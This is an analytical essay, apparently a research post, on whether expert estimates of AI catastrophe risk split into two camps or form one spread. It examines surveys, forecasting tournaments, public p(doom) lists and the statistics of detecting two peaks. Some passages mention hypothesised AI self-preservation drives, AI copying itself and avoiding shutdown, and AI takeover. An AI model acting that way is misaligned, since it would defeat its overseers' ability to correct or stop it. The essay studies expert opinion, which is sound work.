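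Grace and colleagues also report a far larger difference, which would be strong evidence for camps if it were correct, but one of the figures behind it is probably a mistake. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought more give extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. But another table gives the first group a median of 5% for the same outcome, which is impossible if 71% were above 10%. The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the 38% of all respondents who gave at least 10%, because almost everyone who had thought a moderate amount would have to be below 10%. The difference between medians of 9% and 5% is safer to use.

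The surveys' closest measure of specialisation is how much prior thought respondents had given the subject, but it is an imprecise one. Respondents in the second-highest category had thought enough to form their own views, which could be about unemployment or inequality. Only 10.3% chose the highest category, for people with a particular interest in the subject. AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community, since nearly all members of that community would choose that category. The paper reports 1,113 people in the top two categories, so roughly three-quarters of them did not claim a particular interest.

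The comparison also can't show whether thinking about AI risk raises people's estimates. As Grace and colleagues point out, people who are already worried have more reason to think about it.

Some machine-learning authors who do not specialise in safety evidently hold estimates as high as those typical of MIRI. In 2023, at least five of every hundred answers to the general question were 70% or more. Suppose all of the 10.3% were safety researchers and answered as Bensinger's respondents did on the misalignment question, where 21% gave 70% or more. They would then account for about two of those five answers, and the rest would have come from people outside the safety community.

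### Whether "5%" means 5%

Some critics suspect that people who answer 5% mean something far smaller, such as 0.01% or even 0.000001%, because they aren't used to putting numbers on unlikely events. Karger and colleagues found some support for this in an experiment where they showed college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for estimates in the form "1 in X". The estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than when the researchers asked in the ordinary way.

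If the critics are right, the surveys are misleading about the shape of opinion as well as its level. In log-odds, 5% is −2.9 and 0.01% is −9.2, more than two and a half standard deviations apart on the fitted curve. Moving most of the 5% answers that far down would leave a gap just below 10%. What looks like a single spread of opinion could then be two groups, one that thinks the risk is negligible and another that thinks it is substantial.

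Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for much smaller numbers, but these hardly affect the median or the mean. This is a good argument. If a quarter of respondents to the 100-year version really did answer 0.1% or less, that supports it further, because it shows that many people were willing to type very small numbers when they meant them.

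She also notes that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen the million-fold effect only once. Machine-learning authors are used to working with numbers and might not show the effect. Even if they did, the lower estimates wouldn't necessarily be better, since a list of rare events could pull people's answers down just as an ordinary percentage question could pull them up.

Her argument from prior thought is less convincing. She says that if examples of rare events lowered people's estimates, those who had thought a lot about AI would tend to have lower estimates, because they would already have come across such examples. Their estimates are similar or somewhat higher. But worried people are more likely to think about the subject, which could hide any drop caused by such examples.

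Grace's other argument depends on the shape of the distribution. Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, and she argues that it would be strange if all of them also meant something tiny, and just as strange if many people really were above 10% but few were near 5%. The second step assumes that opinion has no large gap in it. Someone who thinks researchers fall into two camps would expect such a gap, so the argument supports taking the 5% answers literally only if we already have reason to favour one broad spread.

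## Studies that report two groups of experts

A study can report two groups of experts because it surveyed one population and found that its members fell into two groups, or because it recruited two kinds of people and compared them. Only the first kind of result is evidence that the population is divided. The studies people usually cite as evidence of camps include both kinds, and their headlines rarely make clear which is which.

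### "Controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent"

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and concluded that they cluster into two viewpoints. One group sees AI as a "controllable tool", software that its owners can switch off. The other sees it as an "uncontrollable agent" and expects advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation.

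Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of the people emailed had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. The ERA:AI participants make up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Field's breakdown by occupation (66.3% academics, 16.3% industry, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others) fits 86 people exactly but is impossible for all 111 respondents. Eight of those 86 would be safety researchers. Their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably seven or eight of them.

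Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. To write the statements, Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments from transcripts of 42 interviews with AI researchers, then reworded the nine most common objections. Although the paper's title includes "P(doom)", Field reports no questions in which respondents estimated a probability, so the survey can't show whether catastrophe estimates form one peak or two.

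The two viewpoints come from correlations between the statements. Field drew a network of the most strongly correlated statements, joining any two with a line if their correlation was at least 0.25. People who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Those statements form the "tool" cluster. The "agent" cluster contains the statements that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

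These clusters group statements rather than people, and a single broad spread of opinion could also produce them. Suppose respondents differ only in how worried they are, and their worry follows a single bell curve. Each answer depends partly on worry and partly on chance, and worry has a correlation of 0.6 with agreement with each "agent" statement and −0.6 with each "tool" statement. Any two statements from the same cluster then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is enough for a line in the network, and any two from different clusters have a correlation of −0.36. In this example, the respondents form one group, and the network shows two clusters because Field deliberately included statements for and against concern about AI.

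The published percentages also show that many respondents held a mixture of the two views. Before reading anything, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements, although the statements belong to opposite clusters. The two answers are compatible, since someone who puts the risk at 5% and often hears people say 50% could easily think it is both overstated and worth worrying about.

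An analyst could look for groups of people by reversing the scores for the "tool" statements, adding up each person's answers and checking whether the totals have two peaks. Field reports no such analysis. Even if the totals had two peaks, the catastrophe estimates might not, because the statements measure what kind of thing people think AI is rather than how dangerous they think it is. One respondent called it a misconception that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI rather than from slow harms to society, such as inequality and fake news. A person with that view could reject the whole "agent" cluster and still give a high catastrophe estimate. Two groups with different average estimates can also form a single peak when combined, as men's and women's heights do.

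Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, three of them about dangers from advanced technology, and then asked for the same ratings again. The ratings hardly changed. Field takes this as support for robust and distinct worldviews, but the support is weak because a few minutes of reading would probably not change the ratings of people in the middle of a single distribution either.

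### Familiarity with safety concepts

Respondents who knew more about AI safety research tended to be more worried. Of those who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field found a smaller difference for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents familiar with it, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of those who weren't.

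In the detailed results, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had at most heard the name. The abstract instead gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

The comparison for scalable oversight is based on few people. About 23% of respondents were familiar with the concept, so the 15% of them who thought we can always turn off a bad AI were three or four people. The safety researchers also account for part of the difference. Their average rating for that statement was 1.29 out of 5, which is too low for any of the seven to have agreed. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%, still well below 41%.

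Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. As with the AI Impacts comparison by prior thought, the causation could also run the other way, with sceptics being less inclined to learn about the research. The relationship is too weak to define two camps. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so a linear fit would explain about 5% of the variation in that belief.

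### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected the probabilities that Field's survey lacks. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. Some were experts in one of these areas or in existential risk generally. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events no more than two years away.

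*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe, meaning that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

The institute chose the two groups in advance by background rather than opinion, so the roughly eightfold difference between their median estimates for extinction is a real finding. It is much less clear that the answers fall into two clusters. The medians are 2.1 apart in log-odds. If each group's answers formed a bell curve on that scale, the combined answers could have two peaks only if at least one group had a standard deviation below 1.05. If that group were the AI experts, two-thirds of their estimates would have to fall between about 1% and 8%, a narrower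 spread than in any of the surveys of safety researchers.

The superforecasters and experts disagreed widely in the tournament that a commenter on the 2026 summit survey cited. Leaving out seven zeros, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37%. The shape of that distribution depends on the scale. On a chart from 0% to 100%, every estimate from one in a million up to the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would be within half a percentage point of the left edge, and the only visible tail would run to the right. In log-odds, one in a million is 8.3 units below 0.38%, while 37% is only 5 units above it, so the longer tail runs to the left. The biggest disagreements on this scale are among people whose estimates would look the same on the first chart.

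A low tail this long could contain a separate group of people who consider extinction from AI practically impossible. The seven estimates of zero belong with this group but can't be placed on the log-odds scale. Six of the seven seem to have come from superforecasters, according to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*. But estimates of one in a million and one in ten thousand could come from the same view, since few people have practice telling such small numbers apart.

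Other results from the tournament are more consistent with a general tendency to worry than with a division specific to AI. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's 2023 summary, reports that people with higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics. The experts and superforecasters also had different social circles. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, as a commenter on the announcement pointed out. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who had signed up were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If so, a more representative group of experts might have a median closer to that of the superforecasters.

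Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even though they were paid to persuade each other. This doesn't show how many groups there were, because stubborn people whose estimates formed a single broad spread would also have kept them. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared experts' and superforecasters' forecasts on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well overall.

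### A study that recruited two sides

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, to find out why discussion had changed so little. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, recommended mainly by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. The team expected them to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

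This study's design guaranteed two groups, because the team recruited from both ends of the range and left out the middle, where many people are. It therefore can't show that experts are divided between estimates of about 0.1% and about 20%, though it is sometimes cited as showing this. The tournament's median AI expert, at 3% for extinction, would have been too worried for the lower group and probably not worried enough for the higher one. The same is true of the median machine-learning author in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, at 5%, and even of the median respondent in the 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers, at 10%.

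All 22 participants estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The team defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year throughout.

| Estimates | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.1% | 0.54% | 0.0000001–3% |
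| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4–65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by 20%, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds. Much of this convergence had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one made no change.

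The eleventh skeptic only corrected a typing error, which the report lists as a change from 0.0000001% to 0.0001%. Both estimates would round to zero on a percentage chart, but on the log-odds scale they are 6.9 units apart, more than the distance between the two groups' medians. Clusters of very low estimates on this scale call for caution, because a typing error can move an estimate that far.

The report lists every participant's estimate, so we can see how distinct the two sides' estimates were. The next table groups them into ranges where each boundary is ten times the last, so the ranges are roughly equal in width in log-odds. An answer on a boundary counts in the higher range.

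| Estimate | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.001–0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01–0.1% | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1–1% | 6 | 4 |
| 1–10% | 4 | 5 |
| 10% or more | 9 | 9 |

At the start, the distribution of pooled estimates had a slight dip between 1% and 10%, which was gone by the end. The two groups' final estimates didn't overlap, but the highest among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%. A reader who saw only the pooled final estimates couldn't tell that the researchers had assembled two opposing groups. Pooling can therefore hide known groups, at least in a sample of 22.

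The skeptics also disagreed among themselves, with final estimates that spanned 9.9 units of log-odds, more than the 5.3 units between the two sides' medians. Calling the skeptics a camp makes more sense if it means that they share reasons for thinking the risk is low than if it means that they share an estimate.

### The 2026 expert panel

The institute's more recent work shows how much estimates depend on the expected speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, first assuming slow progress up to 2030 and then rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the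 rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The summary gives no quartiles for this question, so it can't show whether the experts form one group or two. A catastrophe on this scale would leave most people alive and might not be existential.

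The medians do allow a rough test of whether disagreement about the speed of progress could split experts into two camps. Suppose half of all experts were sure that progress would be slow, the other half were sure it would be rapid, and each half had the median reported for its scenario. Their medians for 2100 would be 2% and 10%, which are 1.7 apart in log-odds. The combined estimates would form two peaks only if at least one half had a standard deviation below 0.85, and the answers in every survey so far have been much more widely spread. Even a complete split over the speed of progress would therefore probably not produce two peaks. The weak correlation between timelines and risk among safety leaders in the 2026 summit survey suggests that views about speed have an even smaller effect on risk estimates than this test assumes.

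Experts and superforecasters also gave much closer estimates for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters therefore differ from experts mostly on the most extreme outcomes and aren't less worried about AI in general.

### The best case for camps

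The best evidence for camps in these studies is how participants in the 2023 discussions reasoned. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on such arguments. They often started from the fact that less intelligent species may die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. People who reason in the same way and reach similar estimates form a camp in a much stronger sense than people who only give the same number.

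These differences persisted despite a serious effort to resolve them. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants about dozens of events that might happen by 2030 and how each would change their estimates. One of the most useful questions was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to reduce the disagreement in a typical pair, with one person from each side, by only about 5%.

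The two sides also trusted different people. The team asked what participants would think if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own catastrophe estimates by 2030. The concerned side would become much less worried, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change their estimates. If each side learns mainly from its own members, their disagreement could last for years. In Field's sample, which nobody had sorted by estimate, related opinions about AI also tended to go together, although the correlations were modest.

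Recruiting people with opposing views is one problem with this case. Another is that part of the disagreement is about timing. Both sides thought AI would probably surpass human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned. But the median skeptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The two groups gave similar probabilities (30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned) that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people's lives very bad within the next thousand years. A question that stops at 2100 covers nearly all of the concerned group's worries but leaves out most of the skeptics', so it can make a disagreement about dates look like one about whether AI is dangerous.

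The other problem is that, if the two camps are real, most safety researchers belong to the same one. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, and the safety researchers recruited for the project were in the concerned camp, where final estimates ran from 2.4% to 55%. The split would therefore be mostly between the safety field and people outside it.

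## Lists of publicly stated estimates

Many people have given catastrophe estimates under their own names in books, interviews and posts, and several groups have collected them. Unlike most of the surveys, these lists let a reader look up who holds a view and why. But the people listed are not a sample from a defined population, and each answered whatever question they or their interviewer had in mind.

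### How estimates get onto a list

Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, published a spreadsheet of estimates in 2020. In his introductory post, *Database of existential risk estimates*, he explained that he had gathered every quantitative estimate of existential risk he could find because people kept relying on one informal survey from 2008. According to CSER, the Cambridge centre, anyone can add to the spreadsheet, but Aird reviews it. The May 2020 version lists nine estimates for AI, two from surveys and seven from individuals or pairs of authors (Aird, 2020). A separate sheet contains estimates that assume something else happens first. According to the live version's front page, Aird last updated it in May 2023.

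AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* draws heavily on Aird's work. It lists 25 estimates by 15 people, with a column for what each person was estimating, and marks each person's most recent figure. AI Impacts calls the page an early draft and hasn't changed it since December 2023.

The campaign group PauseAI publishes a ranked *List of p(doom) values* for a general audience. In May 2026, the list had 22 named people, four group estimates and five other dangers for comparison, such as Russian roulette and shark attacks. PauseAI does not say how it chose the people, and the page ends with an invitation to join the campaign. PauseAI does warn that people define doom differently and often leave out the time horizon.

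Wikipedia's volunteer-edited table is longer, with 39 people. They include safety researchers, but also two technology journalists, a live streamer and a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission. For 23 of the 39, the table gives a range or a one-sided limit, such as "10–90%" or ">0%", which an analyst would have to convert to a single number before drawing a histogram.

Some entries also misstate the date or meaning of their source. The table dates an estimate of 5–50% by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, to May 2025, but the source is an interview from May 2011. It lists Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, at 10–90%. In the passage it quotes, Karnofsky was discussing a scenario in which someone develops transformative AI very soon, and he said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He was describing which views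 he found unreasonable, not giving his own estimate. Plotting the midpoint of the range would attribute to him an estimate of 50% that he never gave.

Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts people into four tiers, from "tractable" to "near-certain", by whether they think external control of AI will be enough. The tiers may be a useful guide to people's arguments, but the compilers defined them, so the chart would show four groups even if the estimates formed one continuous spread.

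### Ten entries, sorted by what people estimated

At first glance, the estimates in these lists fall into three groups, near zero, between about 10% and 25%, and above 90%. The table below sorts ten people's estimates from across that range by outcome instead of by number. The entries for Fodor and Christiano come from Aird, those for Aaronson, Critch, Yudkowsky and Ord from AI Impacts, those for Hubinger and Amodei from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and those for LeCun and Yampolskiy from Wikipedia's table.

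| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, 2024 | below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | none given |
| Scott Aaronson, 2023 | 2% | the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction | none given |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% | human extinction | within ten years |
| Andrew Critch, 2023 | over 90% | humanity does not survive | within 50 years, without major international regulation |
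| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2022 | about 100% | AGI kills everyone | none given |
| Roman Yampolskiy, 2024 | 99.9% or more | AI wipes out humanity | within 100 years |
| James Fodor, 2020 | 0.05% | existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, by one route | within 100 years |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | 10% | existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | by 2120 |
| Paul Christiano, 2019 | 10% | share of the future's expected value lost through failure to align AI | none given |
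| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given |

The four people whose estimates fall between 10% and 25% each estimated something different. Christiano's 10% is an expected loss rather than the probability of an event, so it could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half. Aird records that Christiano also called it "kind of a random number" and said he would give different numbers if asked again.

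Hubinger's and Ord's estimates are similar in size, but Hubinger's covers ten years and Ord's covered a century. If the risk stayed constant, a 10% chance of extinction per decade would give a 65% chance over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If all the risk came in the next ten years, the figure for the century would still be 10%. Converting Hubinger's estimate to Ord's time horizon requires knowing which of these he has in mind.

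Critch, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy make up the group above 90%. Critch's figure assumes no major international effort to regulate AI. Without that assumption he said 80%, which takes him out of the group. The other two are far apart on the log-odds scale. Wikipedia's figure for Yudkowsky is over 95%, or log-odds above 2.9. Yampolskiy has given both 99.9% (log-odds of 6.9) and 99.999999% (18.4), which are farther apart on that scale than 1% and 99%.

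Two of the three people with estimates near zero answered a narrower question. Aaronson counted only extinctions in which the current race to build generative AI plays a central part, and Fodor considered only one route to catastrophe. LeCun's estimate has no such limit, but he is a well-known critic of AI safety concerns rather than a safety researcher. None of the four people clearly below 1% in Wikipedia's table works mainly on AI safety. If a group near zero exists, it consists mostly of people who are not AI safety researchers.

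One person can belong to several of the apparent groups, depending on which outcome is being estimated. The forecaster Peter Wildeford once assigned probabilities to possible futures for this century, and AI Impacts gets 25% by adding up those in which AI causes an existential catastrophe. Only 1.2 percentage points of that are for human extinction. The rest is mostly for a rogue AI taking control of the world, people mistreating animals or digital minds on a vast scale, and a small group seizing power. Wildeford would therefore have been near zero in a survey about extinction, but among the people at 10% to 25% in a survey about existential catastrophe.

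Estimates can vary just as much with the conditions they assume. Adam Gleave, a safety researcher, put the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm at 60–70% with no safety work, 30–40% with a typical amount, and 10–20% in the best case.

Lists can also give different estimates for the same person. AI Impacts lists 10% for Christiano and marks it as his latest estimate, while Wikipedia lists 50%, from April 2023. The 50% is his estimate of the chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20%.

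Disagreements remain after the estimates are sorted by question. Fodor's estimate, a direct reply to Ord, was 200 times lower, though it covered fewer routes. The best-matched pair is Joseph Carlsmith and Nate Soares, who both estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that plan and seek power. In 2021, Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities and got 5%, and Soares used the same six steps and got 77%. The geometric mean is about 61% for Carlsmith's probabilities and must be about 96% for Soares's. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10%, which leaves most of the gap. This is good evidence that two people who understand a question in much the same way can give very different answers, but it doesn't show whether other people's estimates fall between theirs.

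### Which way public statements are biased

When Rob Bensinger published his 2021 survey, Aird noticed that its averages were higher than most of the estimates he had collected. They ranked about fourth highest out of roughly 15, even though many of those estimates came from people at the same organisations.

One explanation is that people hold back high numbers in public. A forum commenter had noticed that they gave lower estimates than usual to people who might be put off by high ones. Bensinger thought researchers sound like sober scientists when they call the risk small but worth attention, and like crackpots when they call it large. Pessimists might also keep quiet for fear of causing a panic. If the first person to publish an estimate happened to be an optimist, other optimists might feel freer to publish theirs.

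Aird replied that this theory predicts high estimates whenever people answer anonymously, but three earlier anonymous surveys had given lower figures than Bensinger's: a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophic risk, the first AI Impacts survey, and the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues. The commenter didn't think the first two counted for much, which seems right. The 2008 survey was old and asked only about extinction by 2100, and AI Impacts had surveyed machine-learning authors. The 2020 survey is a better test because it went to many of the same organisations as Bensinger's.

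Aird's list from 2020 supports his reply. If we take the midpoint of each range, the seven estimates by individuals and pairs have a median of 10%, the same as in that year's anonymous survey, and a mean of about 17%, compared with 23% in the survey. We can't settle the matter with seven estimates of different things, but if social pressure had cut public estimates by half or more, we would expect a larger difference between the medians.

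Other factors push public estimates up. In *Database of existential risk estimates*, Aird pointed out that people who publish such estimates tend to be more worried about existential risk than most, so the lists arguably select for pessimism. Journalists and interviewers also have reason to prefer striking views. Four of the 39 people in Wikipedia's table are there because of interviews with Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*, and two of them said 85%.

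The table could have so many entries at both ends because people with striking views are more likely to be listed. Ten of the 39 people (26%) gave estimates of 70% or above, compared with 15% in the 2026 survey of safety leaders, where nobody was below 5%. This comparison is rough because the people and the questions both differ. Selecting for extreme views would leave fewer estimates in the middle, which could make one broad distribution look like two separate groups.

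Some of the most pessimistic people object to giving a number at all. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, raises concerns about the practice. The lists include Yudkowsky anyway, but they will leave out a less famous researcher who declines to give a number.

Early estimates may also influence later ones. Aird warns that the estimates in his database are probably not very independent, because many of the people who gave them had seen each other's numbers or talked at length. If so, a peak at 5% or 10% could reflect a few early figures that others stayed close to. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament received a list of seven earlier forecasts for AI, and a forum commenter noticed that four of them were exactly 5%. Six of the seven match figures in the 2020 version of Aird's database, so compilations may themselves be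 influencing surveys. The commenter suspected that the list had kept the experts' median near 5% (it was 3% for extinction). But the superforecasters' median was 0.38%, so the list can't have strongly influenced everyone.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, gives a much lower estimate when he takes other people's opinions into account. Wikipedia's table lists his independent impression as more than 50% and his adjusted estimate as 10–20%. Axios reports only the 10–20% figure. If other people on the lists defer to their peers as much as Hinton does, their published estimates will be closer together than their independent views.

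### Statements from 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, supported him in a public post that put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. According to Axios, many people treated the post as either a communications gaffe or fear marketing before Anthropic's planned share sale. Researchers who saw that reaction might be less willing to publish high estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports that some cynics think AI companies stress the dangers to attract regulation that would keep out competitors, so readers might also discount estimates from those companies as too high.

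Even within that article, the deadline changes from "within the next decade" in the main text to "this decade" in the summary at the top, which would leave about four years instead of ten. An entry based on the summary would make Hubinger sound much more alarmed than he is.

In the comments on the 2026 safety leaders' survey, Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at 35%. On Ryan Greenblatt's view of takeovers, which Shlegeris mostly shares, that implies only about a 9% chance of extinction. Greenblatt was also allowing 300 years for extinction to follow a takeover, so Shlegeris's estimate for extinction within the next ten years should be lower still. He is therefore probably less pessimistic than Hubinger on Hubinger's question, even though his 35% is far higher than Hubinger's figure and would look more pessimistic on a histogram of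 raw numbers.

Shlegeris's earlier figures don't form a trend either. AI Impacts lists a 2020 estimate of 50% for existential risk from AI and a 2023 estimate of 25% for an "AI coup". He may have become less worried and then more worried again, or the three figures may differ because they answer different questions.

Hubinger's "over 10%" is only a lower limit, so it could belong in almost any bar of a histogram. Adding Hubinger or Christiano to the survey results could also count him twice, because both work in the surveyed field and may already be among the anonymous respondents. In his latest statement, from September, Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently and thinks most people could then die. He gave no probability that anyone will build it under those conditions, so the statement can't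 go on a histogram.

A single reliable statement is enough to prove that someone holds a view, so lists can establish the range of opinion. Among people who work on AI safety, estimates run from about 5% or lower to nearly 100%, though the lowest and highest are for somewhat different questions. But a list can't show how many people hold each view. If five more people at 90% appeared on Wikipedia's table next month, the field might have become more pessimistic, or *Doom Debates* might have interviewed more people than usual.

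## How far small samples and missing answers limit the verdict

Surveys can show how many people hold each view, which lists of public statements can't. But the surveys of safety researchers are small, so chance alone can produce peaks and gaps in the answers. Many of the people invited never replied, and their answers could have changed the shape of the distribution. The AI Impacts surveys have thousands of respondents but a much lower response rate.

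### Peaks that chance produces

The 2021 survey has 43 single-number answers to the misalignment question, or about four for each bar of a ten-bar histogram. Counts this small vary a lot by chance. Suppose five answers fall in one bar and two in the next. If the two bars were equally popular in the field, each of the seven answers would be as likely to fall in one as in the other, like a coin toss. A split at least this uneven would then occur 45% of the time (58 of 128 possible outcomes).

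The largest drop in the actual chart is from ten answers between 10% and 20% to three between 20% and 30%. If answers were equally likely to fall in either range, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eleven. The chart has nine pairs of neighbouring bars, so one such difference isn't surprising. Five of the ten answers in the taller bar were also exactly 10%. If answers were equally likely to fall in any of the ten bars, 43 answers would produce about three bars taller than their neighbours on average, compared with four in the misalignment chart.

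Small samples also make the size of an upper group uncertain. In the 2026 survey of safety leaders, the 95% interval for the true share giving 70% or more runs from about 8% to 27%. In 2021, nine of 43 people (21%) gave 70% or more on the misalignment question, with an interval of about 11% to 35%. These intervals overlap so much that, even if both surveys had asked the same question, we couldn't tell whether the upper group had grown or shrunk. Narrowing the 2026 interval to three points on either side would take about 550 respondents.

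The intervals also cover only the error that would come from randomly sampling the field. The summit's organisers chose whom to invite, and the invitees chose whether to answer, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### How far apart groups must be for a test to find them

A test's statistical power is its probability of detecting something that is really there. *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* gives the power of the dip test for five distributions known to have two peaks, based on 500 random samples of each size and a 5% significance level. For two of the distributions, the test detected more than one peak in only 9% and 12% of samples of 50. For samples of 100, the figures were 18% and 35%.

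For a third distribution, which had a small second peak, the test rejected a single peak in two of the 500 samples of 50 and in none of the samples of 100. This case is especially relevant because people with high catastrophe estimates are a minority in every survey that covered several organisations. The test did well on only one of the five distributions, succeeding in 95% of samples of 100.

In a small sample, the dip test can reliably detect two groups only if they are far apart. With 50 answers, the dip must exceed about 0.07 for the test to reject a single peak. Two bell curves of equal size and width have a true dip of about 0.017 when their means are three standard deviations apart, 0.046 at four and 0.073 at five. Chance can make the dip in a sample larger than the true one, but the test will still usually miss groups three standard deviations apart, and groups four apart are a borderline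 case. With 100 answers, the threshold falls to about 0.05, so the test is more likely to detect groups four apart.

This agrees fairly well with the labels in *The Bimodality Index*, a paper on gene activity in cancer, which calls a separation of three standard deviations weak bimodality and four or more strong. More data help only up to a point, because the dip test can't detect groups unless they form separate peaks. In an example in *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018), two groups two standard deviations apart give a p-value of 0.31, which is too high to suggest a division.

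Four standard deviations is a very large gap between catastrophe estimates. If the estimates within each of two equal-sized camps had a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, the camps would need medians of about 5% and 95% to be that far apart. With a standard deviation of 1, they would still need medians of about 12% and 88%. A survey of 50 people could therefore easily miss a division that anyone in the field would consider deep.

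If the dip test fails to reject a single peak in a survey this small, we learn almost nothing. In the simulations, the test detected one two-peaked distribution in 9% of samples of 50, and it typically rejected a one-peaked distribution wrongly in 0.5% of samples. At those rates, it fails to reject a single peak in 91% of samples from the two-peaked distribution and 99.5% of samples from the one-peaked one. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should therefore raise the probability of a single peak from 50% to just 52%. A rejection would be much stronger evidence, unless rounded answers had caused it.

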